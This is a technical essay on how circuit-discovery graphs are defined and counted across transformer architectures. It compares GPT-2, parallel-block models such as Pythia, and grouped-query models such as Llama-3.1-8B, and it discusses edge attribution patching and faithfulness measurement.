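# Defining comparable computational graphs across transformer architectures for circuit discovery

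## The graph that circuit discovery prunes

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. One technique, circuit discovery, searches a language model for a circuit, the small part that performs one task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers first represent the whole model as a graph, in which the nodes are the model's components and the edges carry one component's output into another's input. Then they remove as many edges as they can while the model still does the task, and study what is left.

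Researchers have studied circuits most in GPT-2 small. Comparing its circuits with those of other models is difficult because model families differ in how their components connect. Their graphs differ even before pruning, so a difference between two circuits can come from how researchers defined the graphs rather than from the models.

### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token at each position. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

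Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It then sums the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query, and a final matrix maps the sum back to a vector of full width. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width.

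Each component adds its output to the vector it reads instead of overwriting it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. In GPT-2, all the heads in a layer read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer and add their outputs to it. The MLP then reads the updated stream and adds its own output. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

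### Unrolling the sum into edges

Because components only ever add to the stream, its content at any point is a sum with one term for each component that has written so far. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of the i-th layer as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the embedding, fᵢ is whatever the layer computes, and "layer" means either a block of attention heads or an MLP. The stream has dropped out of the formula. In its place is a list of everything that earlier components wrote, and each item on the list becomes an edge from the component that wrote it. An MLP in the last layer of GPT-2 small has an edge from the embedding and from every head and MLP before it, however far back. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this construction the residual rewrite.

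No computer runs the model in this form, which would be very wasteful. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, present the graph as an exact description for reasoning about information flow, with no claim to efficiency. They also explain what an edge amounts to in terms of the model's weights. A component writes to the stream through one matrix and a later component reads from it through another, and the product of the two matrices shows which of the sender's directions the receiver can pick up. An edge may therefore exist in the graph and carry next to nothing. (Most models rescale the stream just before each read. Circuit-discovery methods count that step as part of the receiving node.)

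The graph can also be drawn faithfully without unrolling the stream. Li and Janson do this when they measure single components, treating the successive states of the stream as nodes. In that graph, a head receives all its input through its link to the stream, so cutting the link removes the input from every earlier component at once. Unrolling gives each earlier component its own link to the head, which a search can cut separately. Unrolling also determines what counts as a direct effect, a point that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) make about connectivity in general in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a head in layer 2 influences a head in layer 9, the unrolled graph contains one direct edge between them and many routes through the layers in between, and the search can keep one and drop the others.

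### Three read inputs per head

An MLP reads from the residual stream through one input, while an attention head has three, because separate matrices produce its query, key and value. An earlier component can affect one of these inputs without affecting the others. For example, it might alter the query, which changes which positions the head attends to but not what it copies from each position. When Conmy and colleagues lay out the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, they mark whether each link between heads enters through the query or through the key and value. A graph with a single edge between two heads cannot record this distinction.

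Papers draw these three inputs in two ways. Conmy and colleagues, followed by Bhaskar and colleagues, give the query, key and value a node each and connect these to a fourth node for the head's output. Li and Janson draw one node per head, with three parallel edges into it from every earlier component. They object to the extra nodes because the links inside a head are placeholders that a search cannot remove independently. That seems right, because cutting the link from a head's query node to its output node has the same effect as cutting every edge into the query. These internal links add to the edge count without giving the search any new options.

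### Counting the edges

Take a model with L layers, numbered from 0, each with H heads and one MLP that reads the stream after the heads have written to it. When layer l begins, the components that have already written are the embedding and the H+1 components of each of the l earlier layers. That makes 1 + (H+1)l senders. Each of the H heads has three read inputs, and each read input has an edge from every sender, which gives 3H(1 + (H+1)l) edges. The MLP has one edge from each of the same senders and H more from the heads of its own layer. The edges that end in layer l therefore number

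(3H+1)(1 + (H+1)l) + H

The output node has an edge from the embedding and from every component in the model, which is 1 + L(H+1) edges. The total is

Σ [(3H+1)(1 + (H+1)l) + H] + 1 + L(H+1), with l running from 0 to L−1.

For GPT-2 small, L and H are both 12, so the factor 3H+1 is 37. The number of senders rises by 13 per layer, from 1 in layer 0 to 144 in layer 11, for a total of 870. Multiplying by 37 gives 32,190 edges. The edges from heads to the MLP of their own layer add 12 × 12 = 144, and the edges into the output add 157. The total is 32,491, the same figure that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives for the model.

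The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of layers and of the number of heads. For CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 40 layers of 40 heads, the count is about 3.88 million, which matches the number Bhaskar and colleagues report.

Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small. That is 432 more than 32,491, or three more for each of the model's 144 heads, which matches the number the placeholder links would add. In one of their runs, they left the heads unsplit and used a single edge from each earlier component to each head. By the same arithmetic as above, that graph has 11,611 edges.

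| How the graph treats a head's inputs | Where it appears | Edges in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| One edge from each earlier component | Conmy and colleagues, one run | 11,611 |
| Three edges into one node | Li and Janson | 32,491 |
| Separate query, key and value nodes | Conmy and colleagues | 32,923 |

### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and patching

To decide which edges to keep, a researcher needs a task, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a measure of success. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), for which Wang and colleagues (2023) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

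Each clean prompt of this sort has a corrupted partner, which keeps the form of the sentence but removes the clue. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so that little in the prompt favors "Mary" over "John". Conmy and colleagues replace all three names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. In their view, swapping in a random name yields a circuit for telling the right name from a random one, which is a different task from producing the indirect object.

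Patching means running the model on the clean prompt while overwriting some activation with the value it had on the corrupted prompt. If the researcher patches a node, every later component receives the corrupted value. Patching an edge changes what one receiver gets at one read input and leaves everything else the sender feeds alone. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node v, with any set of edges patched, as

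input to v = Σ [iₑ zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) z′ᵤ]

The sum runs over the edges e into v. Here zᵤ is the output of the sender u in the current run, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and iₑ is 1 if e is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The value zᵤ may differ from the sender's output on a clean run, since some of the sender's own inputs may be corrupted, and this affects outputs further down the graph. Some researchers use zeros or an average instead of the corrupted value. The argument against zeros is that they can put the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use, so that it breaks even when the component did nothing for the task.

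Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output node and works back towards the input. At each node, it patches the incoming edges one at a time and measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified model. The divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. ACDC permanently removes an edge if patching it raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, and keeps it otherwise.

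On IOI, with unsplit heads and τ = 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all of them in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. The run took eight minutes on a single A100 GPU. With the inputs split and a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of the 32,923 edges and included several heads that the earlier work had not documented. It is hard to say whether those heads are errors of ACDC or omissions from the hand-made circuit. The method is also somewhat arbitrary, since Conmy and colleagues found that on one task the order in which ACDC visited the edges affected the result.

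### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a run of the model for each edge it tests, which is bearable for GPT-2 small and hopeless for a graph with millions of edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the runs with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the edge from sender u to receiver v is

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

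L is a loss, which for IOI is the negative logit difference, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to the receiver's input. The first factor is the change that patching would make to the sender's contribution to that input. Multiplying it by the gradient gives the effect that patching would have on the loss if the loss changed linearly between the clean and corrupted values.

This saves computation because the two factors can be computed separately. One run on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt give the differences for all senders, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all read inputs. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 read inputs (36 for the heads and one for the MLP in each layer, plus the output). Each edge's score is the product of its sender's difference and its read input's gradient. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and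 keeps the top n, which can include edges that work against the task as well as those that help it.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the true effects of patching on a Python docstring task in a four-layer model. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP tended to overestimate the effects by about a factor of two. EAP still recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks, including IOI. EAP fails completely where the gradient is zero. This rules out KL divergence from the untouched model as the loss, because that divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, where every gradient is therefore zero.

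Hanna and colleagues address the zero gradients with a variant they call EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older method for tracing a model's output to its input. It keeps the first factor and averages the second over m points on the straight line from the corrupted embeddings to the clean ones:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), with k running from 1 to m.

Here z and z′ without a subscript are the clean and corrupted embeddings of the whole prompt. Five points are enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but still far less than patching every edge.

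On subject-verb agreement, EAP's top 100 edges contained no circuit, and neither did its top 200. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edge in the selection. Such a head receives only corrupted input, which has the same effect as leaving it out, so the clean-up step deletes it. In this case, the deletions continued until nothing remained. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP.

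### Faithfulness

High scores for single edges do not guarantee that the edges work together. The test is to patch everything outside the proposed circuit at the same time and see how much of the task survives. Hanna and colleagues normalize the result as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is now the circuit's score on the task (for IOI, its average logit difference), b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted ones. A circuit at 1 does as well as the whole model, and a circuit at 0 recovers nothing. Values above 1 are possible, since a circuit may leave out components that hold the model back. Mueller and colleagues put the score of an empty circuit where b′ stands. With corrupted-prompt patching the two agree, because a model with every edge patched behaves exactly as it would on the corrupted prompt.

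Conmy and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.24 for the hand-traced IOI circuit and 4.11 for all of GPT-2 small. If the two names have equal logits on the corrupted prompts, so that b′ is near zero, the circuit's faithfulness is about 0.79.

Hanna and colleagues found that IOI circuits built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8, while those built from EAP and EAP-IG scores, which need less compute, levelled off around 0.6 when the loss was the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues ran broader tests, including IOI on GPT-2 small and on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and found that EAP-IG performed best on average across tasks and models.

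A faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit, since adding edges tends to raise the score. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's edges. They report the area under the curve, which is larger when circuits do the task well, and the area between the curve and 1, which grows when circuits depart from the full model's behaviour in either direction.

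### A choice made before the search

The number of edges that a percentage represents depends on how the graph is defined. One percent of the edges in GPT-2 small is about 325 if each attention head has three inputs and about 116 if each has one. Conmy and colleagues treat the choice of graph as a separate step before any patching, and Li and Janson state that a model has no unique graph. This is tolerable for work on a single model, because the researcher chooses one graph and uses it for every task, so the circuits can be compared with one another.

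The same graph may not fit two different models. In some architectures, the heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input, so the graph lacks the H edges per layer that would otherwise run from the heads to that MLP. In others, several query heads share one key and one value, so a graph that gives each head three separate inputs is inaccurate. Some researchers use learned features as nodes instead of heads and MLPs. A search cannot find an edge that is missing from its graph, so the absence of that edge from the circuit is not evidence about how the model does the task.

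Hanna and colleagues warn that comparing circuits across tasks and models can mislead researchers about the underlying mechanisms, and they recommend testing what the components do as well as counting the ones that two circuits share. When the models have different architectures, a researcher has to decide before counting which nodes and read inputs of one model correspond to which in the other, and what to do with those that have no counterpart.

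## Sequential and parallel attention and MLP blocks

In some model families, a layer's attention heads and MLP read the residual stream at the same point, so their graphs have no edges from heads to the MLP in the same layer. GPT-2 small has 144 such edges.

### The two layer equations

Let x be the stream at the start of a layer, and let Attn(x) be the sum of everything the layer's heads write. The output of a sequential block is

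x + Attn(x) + MLP(x + Attn(x))

and the output of a parallel block is

x + Attn(x) + MLP(x)

The two formulas differ only in the MLP's input. Both omit the rescaling of the stream before each read, which also varies between models. In Cerebras's code, GPT-J uses one rescaling step for both reads, and GPT-NeoX uses a separate step for each. This difference doesn't affect the graph, because rescaling counts as part of the receiving node.

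EleutherAI used the parallel form in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, and Google used it in PaLM. TransformerLens, a software library many researchers use to read and alter activations, has a separate class for parallel blocks. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* also lists Phi, CodeGen, Cohere's models and some versions of Falcon under that class. The Qwen, Gemma and Llama models that Mueller and colleagues tested are sequential, like GPT-2. So are DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the latter released in 2025. A model's family name doesn't reliably identify its form, since versions of Falcon differ. For a new release, the reliable check is the code of a single layer, which shows whether the attention output goes into the MLP.

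Designers chose parallel blocks mainly for speed, since attention and the MLP can start at the same time instead of the MLP waiting for attention to finish. Cerebras' *Model Description* puts the increase in GPT-J's throughput at about 15 percent, and recommends the parallel design where devices need to exchange as little data as possible. When several devices share the work of one sequential layer, they have to add up their partial results after attention and again after the MLP, but with a parallel block they can do this once.

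### What the graph loses

Each MLP in a parallel model has H fewer incoming edges than in a sequential one, so the whole graph has L × H fewer. A parallel model of GPT-2 small's shape has 32,347 edges, less than half a percent fewer than the sequential version. Every remaining edge also exists in the sequential graph.

The effect on the number of paths is much larger. This count uses the version of the graph with one edge from each earlier component to each head. At each layer of a sequential model, a path from the embedding to the output can go through one of the H heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 2(H+1) options per layer and (2(H+1))^L paths in total. In a parallel layer, a path can go through one head, the MLP, or neither, which gives H+2 options per layer and (H+2)^L paths in total. Each parallel layer has H fewer options because a path can't go through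 a head and then the MLP in the same layer.

| For 12 layers of 12 heads | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, three inputs per head | 32,491 | 32,347 |
| Edges, one input per head | 11,611 | 11,467 |
| Longest chain of components | 24 | 12 |
| Paths, one input per head | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 5.7 × 10¹³ |
| Successive states of the stream | 25 | 13 |

The parallel model has about 1,700 times fewer paths, or about 3,000 times fewer if each head has three inputs. These figures count every path equally, although most paths probably carry almost no signal, so they are weak evidence of how much ability a model loses.

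The difference is easiest to see in the first layer. GPT-2's first MLP has 13 incoming edges, one from the embedding and twelve from heads. In a parallel model such as Pythia, the first MLP has only the edge from the embedding. Pythia also adds no position vector to the stream, so the output of its first MLP depends only on the current token. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one name, that output changes only at the name's position. In GPT-2 it can change at every later position too, because the heads have already moved information there. Pythia's first MLP is therefore closer to an extension of the embedding than to GPT-2's first MLP, even though the two occupy the same place in their models.

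In the last layer of a parallel model, each attention head has one outgoing edge, to the output. GPT-2's last-layer heads also feed the last MLP, so patching one of them can change the prediction both directly and through that MLP.

### The same algorithm at different depths

Suppose a model handles subject-verb agreement in two steps. A head copies the subject's number to the position before the verb, and an MLP turns it into a preference for "is" or "are". Both steps can happen in layer 5 of a sequential model, but if the head is in layer 5 of a parallel model, the MLP has to be in layer 6 or later.

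All other steps follow the same rule in both designs. A head must be in a later layer than any head or MLP it reads from, and an MLP must be in a later layer than any other MLP it reads from. A circuit of only heads could therefore sit at the same depth in both models, while one that alternates between heads and MLPs could need twice as many layers in the parallel model. A researcher cannot correct for this by shifting or rescaling the layer numbers, because the number of extra layers depends on the circuit.

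In a sequential model, a chain of at most 2l components can come before a head in layer l. A parallel model has room for the same chain before a head in layer 2l, so that layer is the upper limit. For an MLP in layer l, the limit is layer 2l+1.

If a circuit in GPT-2 contains none of the 144 same-layer edges, all of its connections could exist at the same layers in a parallel model. Otherwise, the delay is at most the largest number of same-layer edges on any one path.

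To compare two circuits, the researcher also has to decide how to handle the 144 edges. One option is coarsening, which merges each layer's heads and MLP into one node and gives both models the same graph of 14 nodes and 91 edges. This hides which heads matter, which is usually what the researcher wanted to know. Another option is to keep the heads and MLPs separate, leave the 144 edges permanently switched on in GPT-2, and search over the 32,347 edges that both models have. GPT-2's circuit may then look smaller than it is, because its edge count excludes those 144 edges. The second option seems better for most purposes, provided that the researcher also reports how much faithfulness drops when those edges are patched.

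### Scoring edges that do not exist

Code written for GPT-2 can run on a parallel model without an error and still give wrong results. It can compute both factors of an EAP score for a head and the MLP in the same layer, even though no edge connects them in a parallel model. The product of these factors is usually not zero, while the true effect of patching the nonexistent edge is zero.

At most 144 edges are affected. A random sample of 100 edges would contain fewer than one of them on average, but the circuit's edges are chosen by score, and the false edge between a head and the MLP in the same layer will score high if the head's output changes a lot between the prompts and the MLP has a large gradient. That edge takes the place of a real one in the circuit. It can also keep the head from being deleted in the clean-up step, which removes components with no outgoing edges.

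The faithfulness test can also go wrong, and how easy the error is to notice depends on the code. If the code rebuilds each MLP's input by adding up the outputs of all its supposed senders, the MLP receives head outputs it should never get. Even the complete graph then behaves differently from the model, which the researcher will probably notice. A more efficient method leaves the input as it is and adds the difference between the corrupted and current outputs for each edge outside the circuit. The error then disappears when the circuit contains every edge, because the code adds nothing, and when it contains no edges, because every head already produces its corrupted output and the differences are zero. Checks on the complete and empty circuits therefore pass, but the circuits in between can get wrong scores.

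Hanna and colleagues state that every node has edges to all downstream nodes. This holds for both designs if "downstream" refers to the order of computation. It fails for parallel blocks if the code instead takes the order from a list that puts each layer's heads before its MLP. Counting the edges catches this mistake, as does changing one head's output and checking whether the input to the MLP in the same layer changes.

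TransformerLens partly addresses this problem by providing an access point for the stream between attention and the MLP only in sequential blocks. Parallel blocks have no such state, so leaving out the access point stops a script from reading it by mistake. This does not prevent mistakes in EAP, which needs only the heads' outputs and the MLPs' inputs. The code that builds the graph therefore has to check the block type itself, for example through the setting `parallel_attn_mlp`. This setting is off by default in the configuration code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformerConfig.py*, where a comment attributes the parallel form to GPT-J.

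Small helper functions can also depend on blocks being sequential. One in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* sums the constant terms that earlier components have written to the residual stream. It has an option to compute the total at an MLP's input, which includes the constant from attention in the same layer. The documentation mentions no exception for parallel models, where that constant doesn't reach the same layer's MLP.

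### GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for attention heads that serve many tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It describes the two models' macro-architecture as identical because both have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream, but it does not mention that Pythia's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel.

Zhang and colleagues' method does not use edges, so the missing ones cannot distort it directly. It ranks 168 units in each model. A unit is either a head's value and output matrices or one of the two matrices of an MLP. For each of twelve tasks, they took 100 prompts with five paraphrases each, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and averaged it over the paraphrases. They then found the main directions that these gradients share within each layer, treating attention and MLP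 separately. A unit scores highly if it accounts for a large part of those directions and the gradients in its block agree from prompt to prompt. It counts as universal if it is important on many tasks and its directions are similar across them.

In GPT-2, they report nine universal heads, all in layers 0 to 2. As a causal test, they restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with these heads. The logit difference rose on all twelve tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51, and random sets of the same size do not explain the increase.

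In Pythia, no unit in layers 0 to 4 received any label. Eight of the nine universal heads were in layers 9 and 10, and the other was in layer 7. However, the causal test gave them little support. The largest increases were 0.96 and 0.57, on two tasks about gendered pronouns, but a random set of 22 units produced larger increases on the same tasks, 2.12 and 0.73. Only one of the twelve results passed even the lowest significance threshold, which could easily happen by chance. There is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 has task-general heads in its early layers, but it is unclear whether the heads found in Pythia are task-general.

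The label also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold for universal units in GPT-2 by 20 percent, 36 of the 168 units changed category.

They attribute the later position in Pythia to its architecture and training data, and suggest that noisier gradients made the causal test less sensitive. Some evidence for the noise comes from how often each weight's gradient keeps the same sign across five paraphrases. On a scale where random signs would average 0.375, about 80 percent of Pythia's weights cluster near 0.38. They offer no experiment that separates the effects of architecture and training data, and the models differ in block form, positional scheme and training data.

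The edges missing from parallel blocks do not by themselves require these heads to move to layer 9 or 10. By the limit above, any chain of components that ends in a layer-2 head of a sequential model fits into a parallel model by layer 4. Heads in layer 0 need no delay, since they read only the embedding in both designs. Training might still favor later layers for some other reason connected with parallel blocks.

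The other results do not show a consistent delay either. A head in layer 8 of GPT-2 raised the logit difference on two tasks about countries by 0.40 and 0.27, and a head in layer 9 of Pythia raised it by 0.30 and 0.39. On tasks that require a number greater than a given one, the difference runs the other way. GPT-2's most specialized heads for these tasks are mainly in layers 9 and 10, while Pythia has five in layers 5 to 8, along with MLP matrices in layers 10 and 11. (This last comparison is shaky. On Pythia, the clean and corrupted prompts gave such similar results for these tasks that the recovery scores of every ranking method were unstable.)

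To isolate the effect of the block form, researchers would need to train models that differ only in the input to their MLPs, using the same data and positional scheme. They would also need to train each design several times to measure how much the position of such heads varies by chance.

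## Grouped-query attention

Each attention head in GPT-2 small has its own query, key and value weights, so a graph with three inputs per head matches the model exactly. In recent Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, several query heads share the same key and value. An edge from an earlier component into a shared key therefore reaches several heads, and a researcher has to decide whether to count it as one edge or several.

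### How heads share keys and values

In multi-head attention, which GPT-2 uses, each head has its own query, key and value matrices. Multi-query attention keeps a separate query matrix for each head but has only one key matrix and one value matrix per layer. Grouped-query attention lies between the two. It divides the query heads into key-value groups of equal size, and the heads in each group share one key matrix and one value matrix.

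Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads in each layer, so each group of four query heads shares one key-value head. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each query, key and value vector has 128. The table compares the model's weights with those of hypothetical multi-head and multi-query versions.

| Design | Query weights per layer | Key weights per layer (value weights have the same shape) | Keys and values saved per token, all layers |
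|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 32 × 4,096 × 128 | 32 × 4,096 × 128 | 262,144 numbers |
| Grouped-query (the real model) | 32 × 4,096 × 128 | 8 × 4,096 × 128 | 65,536 numbers |
| Multi-query | 32 × 4,096 × 128 | 1 × 4,096 × 128 | 8,192 numbers |

The last column shows why heads share keys and values. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Grouping reduces how much the model has to store and read back, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 100,000-token text takes about 13 GB in Llama-3.1-8B, and would take about 52 GB if every head had its own keys and values. Sharing queries would not shrink the cache, because the model uses each token's query only once.

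Heads in the same group can still attend to different positions, because each has its own query, and can write different outputs to the residual stream, because each has its own output matrix.

### Two graphs of the same model

The grouped graph has one key input and one value input for each key-value group. The ungrouped graph copies these inputs so each query head has its own key input and value input, as in GPT-2. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 49 read inputs in the grouped graph (32 queries, eight keys, eight values and one for the MLP) and 97 in the ungrouped graph.

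With K key-value heads per layer, the number of edges that end in layer l of a sequential model is

(H + 2K + 1)(1 + (H+1)l) + H

If K equals H, this is the formula for GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of senders rises by 33 per layer, from 1 in layer 0 to 1,024 in layer 31, which sums to 16,400 across layers. Edges from heads to the MLP in their own layer add 1,024, and edges into the output add 1,057. The ungrouped graph therefore has 97 × 16,400 + 2,081 = 1,592,881 edges, and the grouped graph has 49 × 16,400 + 2,081 = 805,681.

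| Edges in Llama-3.1-8B that end in | Ungrouped | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 524,800 | 524,800 |
| Keys and values | 1,049,600 | 262,400 |
| MLPs and the output | 18,481 | 18,481 |
| Total | 1,592,881 | 805,681 |

The difference in edge count depends on the size of the groups. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, each with 14 query heads and only two key-value heads. Its graph has 179,749 edges ungrouped and 79,813 grouped, a ratio of 2.25, compared with 1.98 for Llama.

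Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes, including 5 percent of the edges, and Llama-3.1-8B is one of their models. For that model, 5 percent is 79,644 edges in the ungrouped graph and 40,284 in the grouped graph. A researcher can't convert between the two graphs by halving or doubling a circuit's edge count, because the conversion depends on where the edges end. If a circuit's 40,284 grouped edges all end in queries, they make up 2.5 percent of the ungrouped graph. If they all end in keys and values, each becomes four ungrouped edges, and the circuit makes up 10.1 percent.

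Grouping also halves the share of Llama's edges that go into keys and values, from 66 percent to 33 percent. In GPT-2 small, the share is 64 percent. If a researcher used the grouped graph, even a circuit chosen at random would therefore seem to rely on keys and values about half as much in Llama as in GPT-2 small.

### How TransformerLens copies the weights

The library supports both conventions, and a researcher can use either one unintentionally. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), the variable `_W_K` holds the stored key weights, which for Llama-3.1-8B are eight matrices per layer. Accessing `W_K` instead returns 32 matrices, with four consecutive copies of each stored matrix. The value weights work the same way.

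By default, the model computes eight keys at each position from `_W_K`, and the access point for reading or patching keys holds those eight. The library then repeats each key four times when it computes the attention scores, so that every query head has one. A patch at the access point therefore changes the key for a whole group of four query heads.

Turning on `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` makes the model do the copying earlier. The model multiplies its input by the 32 repeated matrices and skips the later repetition. The access point then holds 32 keys, so a script can patch one without changing the other three in its group. Without patching, the setting doesn't change the model's predictions.

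The setting is off by default in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026). Patching single edges also requires `use_split_qkv_input`, which gives every query, key and value its own copy of the incoming stream. Each layer has eight key inputs if only `use_split_qkv_input` is on, which matches the grouped graph, and 32 if both settings are on.

`W_K` has 32 matrices even when the model is running with eight keys, so a script that counts key inputs from the shape of `W_K` will build the ungrouped graph for a model in grouped mode. The numbers of stored keys and query heads are also easy to confuse. Counting from zero, stored key 5 serves query heads 20 to 23, while query head 5 uses stored key 1. A script that treats stored key 5 as belonging to head 5 may run without an error and assign the effect to the wrong head.

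### What ungrouping costs

Ungrouping lets a researcher ask which of the four heads in a group uses something an earlier component wrote. However, patching one head's copy of the key puts the model in a state that it cannot reach by changing its one stored key. The four heads normally receive the same key k, but after the patch, one head receives k′ while the other three still receive k.

Edge patching corrupts one component's contribution and leaves the rest unchanged, so it always produces combinations that would not occur on any real prompt. In the grouped graph, the model's own key matrix still turns each combination into a single key that all four heads share, whereas in the ungrouped graph the four heads can receive keys built from four different sets of edges. A circuit that gives these heads different keys can be faithful in the test and still be a poor guide to editing the model,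 because changing the key matrix affects all four heads.

A compromise between the two graphs makes each stored key and value its own node, with one link to each head that uses it. This adds 64 links per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of 807,729 edges. In GPT-2, such links are the redundant placeholders that Li and Janson objected to. In Llama-3.1-8B, they give the search new options, because cutting a link removes a key from one head and leaves it in place for the other three. The search still cannot give each head a key made from a different set of senders.

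### First-order scores add up, and measured effects need not

EAP scores from the two graphs have an exact relationship. Let Δ be the change that patching makes to the sender's output, and let L(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) be the loss as a function of the four copies of a group's key input. The EAP score of the edge into copy i is

scoreᵢ = Δ · ∇ᵢL

where ∇ᵢL is the gradient with respect to that copy alone. In the grouped graph there is only one input x, and the loss is L(x, x, x, x). When x moves, all four copies move with it, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to x is the sum of the four separate gradients. The score of the shared edge is therefore

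Δ · (∇₁L + ∇₂L + ∇₃L + ∇₄L) = score₁ + score₂ + score₃ + score₄

The same holds for EAP-IG, because the four copies are equal in each of the runs over which it averages.

A researcher can therefore score the ungrouped graph once and get the grouped scores by addition. The ungrouped scores can't be recovered from the grouped ones, because different sets of head scores can have the same sum. The researcher must add the scores before taking absolute values. If four copies of an edge score 0.4, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.3, all four might be included in an ungrouped circuit, but the shared edge scores zero. Conversely, four copies that score 0.25 each would all miss a cutoff of 0.5, but the shared edge would pass with a score of 1.0. The top five percent of edges can therefore contain different connections in the two graphs, even though every score comes from the same gradients.

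Scores for whole components can have the same problem. *Beyond Patching* describes scoring each unit by summing the absolute EAP scores of the edges that touch it. In the example above, the four copies would add 1.4 to the sender's total, while the shared edge would add nothing. When the researcher ungroups the graph, a sender's score either rises or stays the same.

Measured patching effects do not add up in this way. Suppose two heads in a group both find the right name, and either one is enough for a logit difference of 3. Patching the key for one head changes nothing, because the other still finds the name. Patching the shared key disables both and costs the full 3. The separate effects sum to zero. If the model instead needs both heads, patching either copy costs 3, and so does patching the shared key, so the separate effects sum to 6. To second order, the gap between the shared effect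 and the sum of the separate ones is

Σ Δᵀ Hᵢⱼ Δ, over all pairs i < j

where Hᵢⱼ contains the mixed second derivatives of the loss with respect to copies i and j. The gap comes from interactions between heads, which first-order scores leave out. So the fact that EAP scores add up says nothing about their accuracy. In the example with two interchangeable heads, both gradients may be close to zero, in which case the EAP score of the shared edge will be close to zero as well, and wrong.

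Errors of this kind can be large even where no heads share keys. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-2 head in layer 4 that detects repeated tokens and ranks seventh among all heads on IOI by measured effect. First-order attribution underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, and a correction based on second derivatives raises it to 12th. With such a correction in a grouped-query model, the scores of the copies would no longer sum to the score of the shared edge, because only the shared edge's correction includes the interactions between heads.

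### Group patching in Mistral-7B

*A Implies B* (2024) ran into a related problem in its search for the heads that Mistral-7B uses in propositional logic. Like Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads per layer. Each prompt contains several worked examples, followed by two rules (such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E"), the truth values of some letters, and a question about the truth value of C. The model has to begin a short proof by naming the relevant fact. In the corrupted prompt, the question is about E instead, so a different rule and fact are relevant.

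The researchers first patched the output of one head at a time. They suspected that this could hide important heads, because other heads in the same group might do a similar job and keep the model on its original answer. They therefore patched all four heads of each group together, and heads 24 to 27 in layer 9 had a strong effect. Heads 25 and 26 had shown only faint effects when patched alone. Both attend mostly to the end of the rule that the question is about, so the researchers added them to the circuit as heads that locate the rule.

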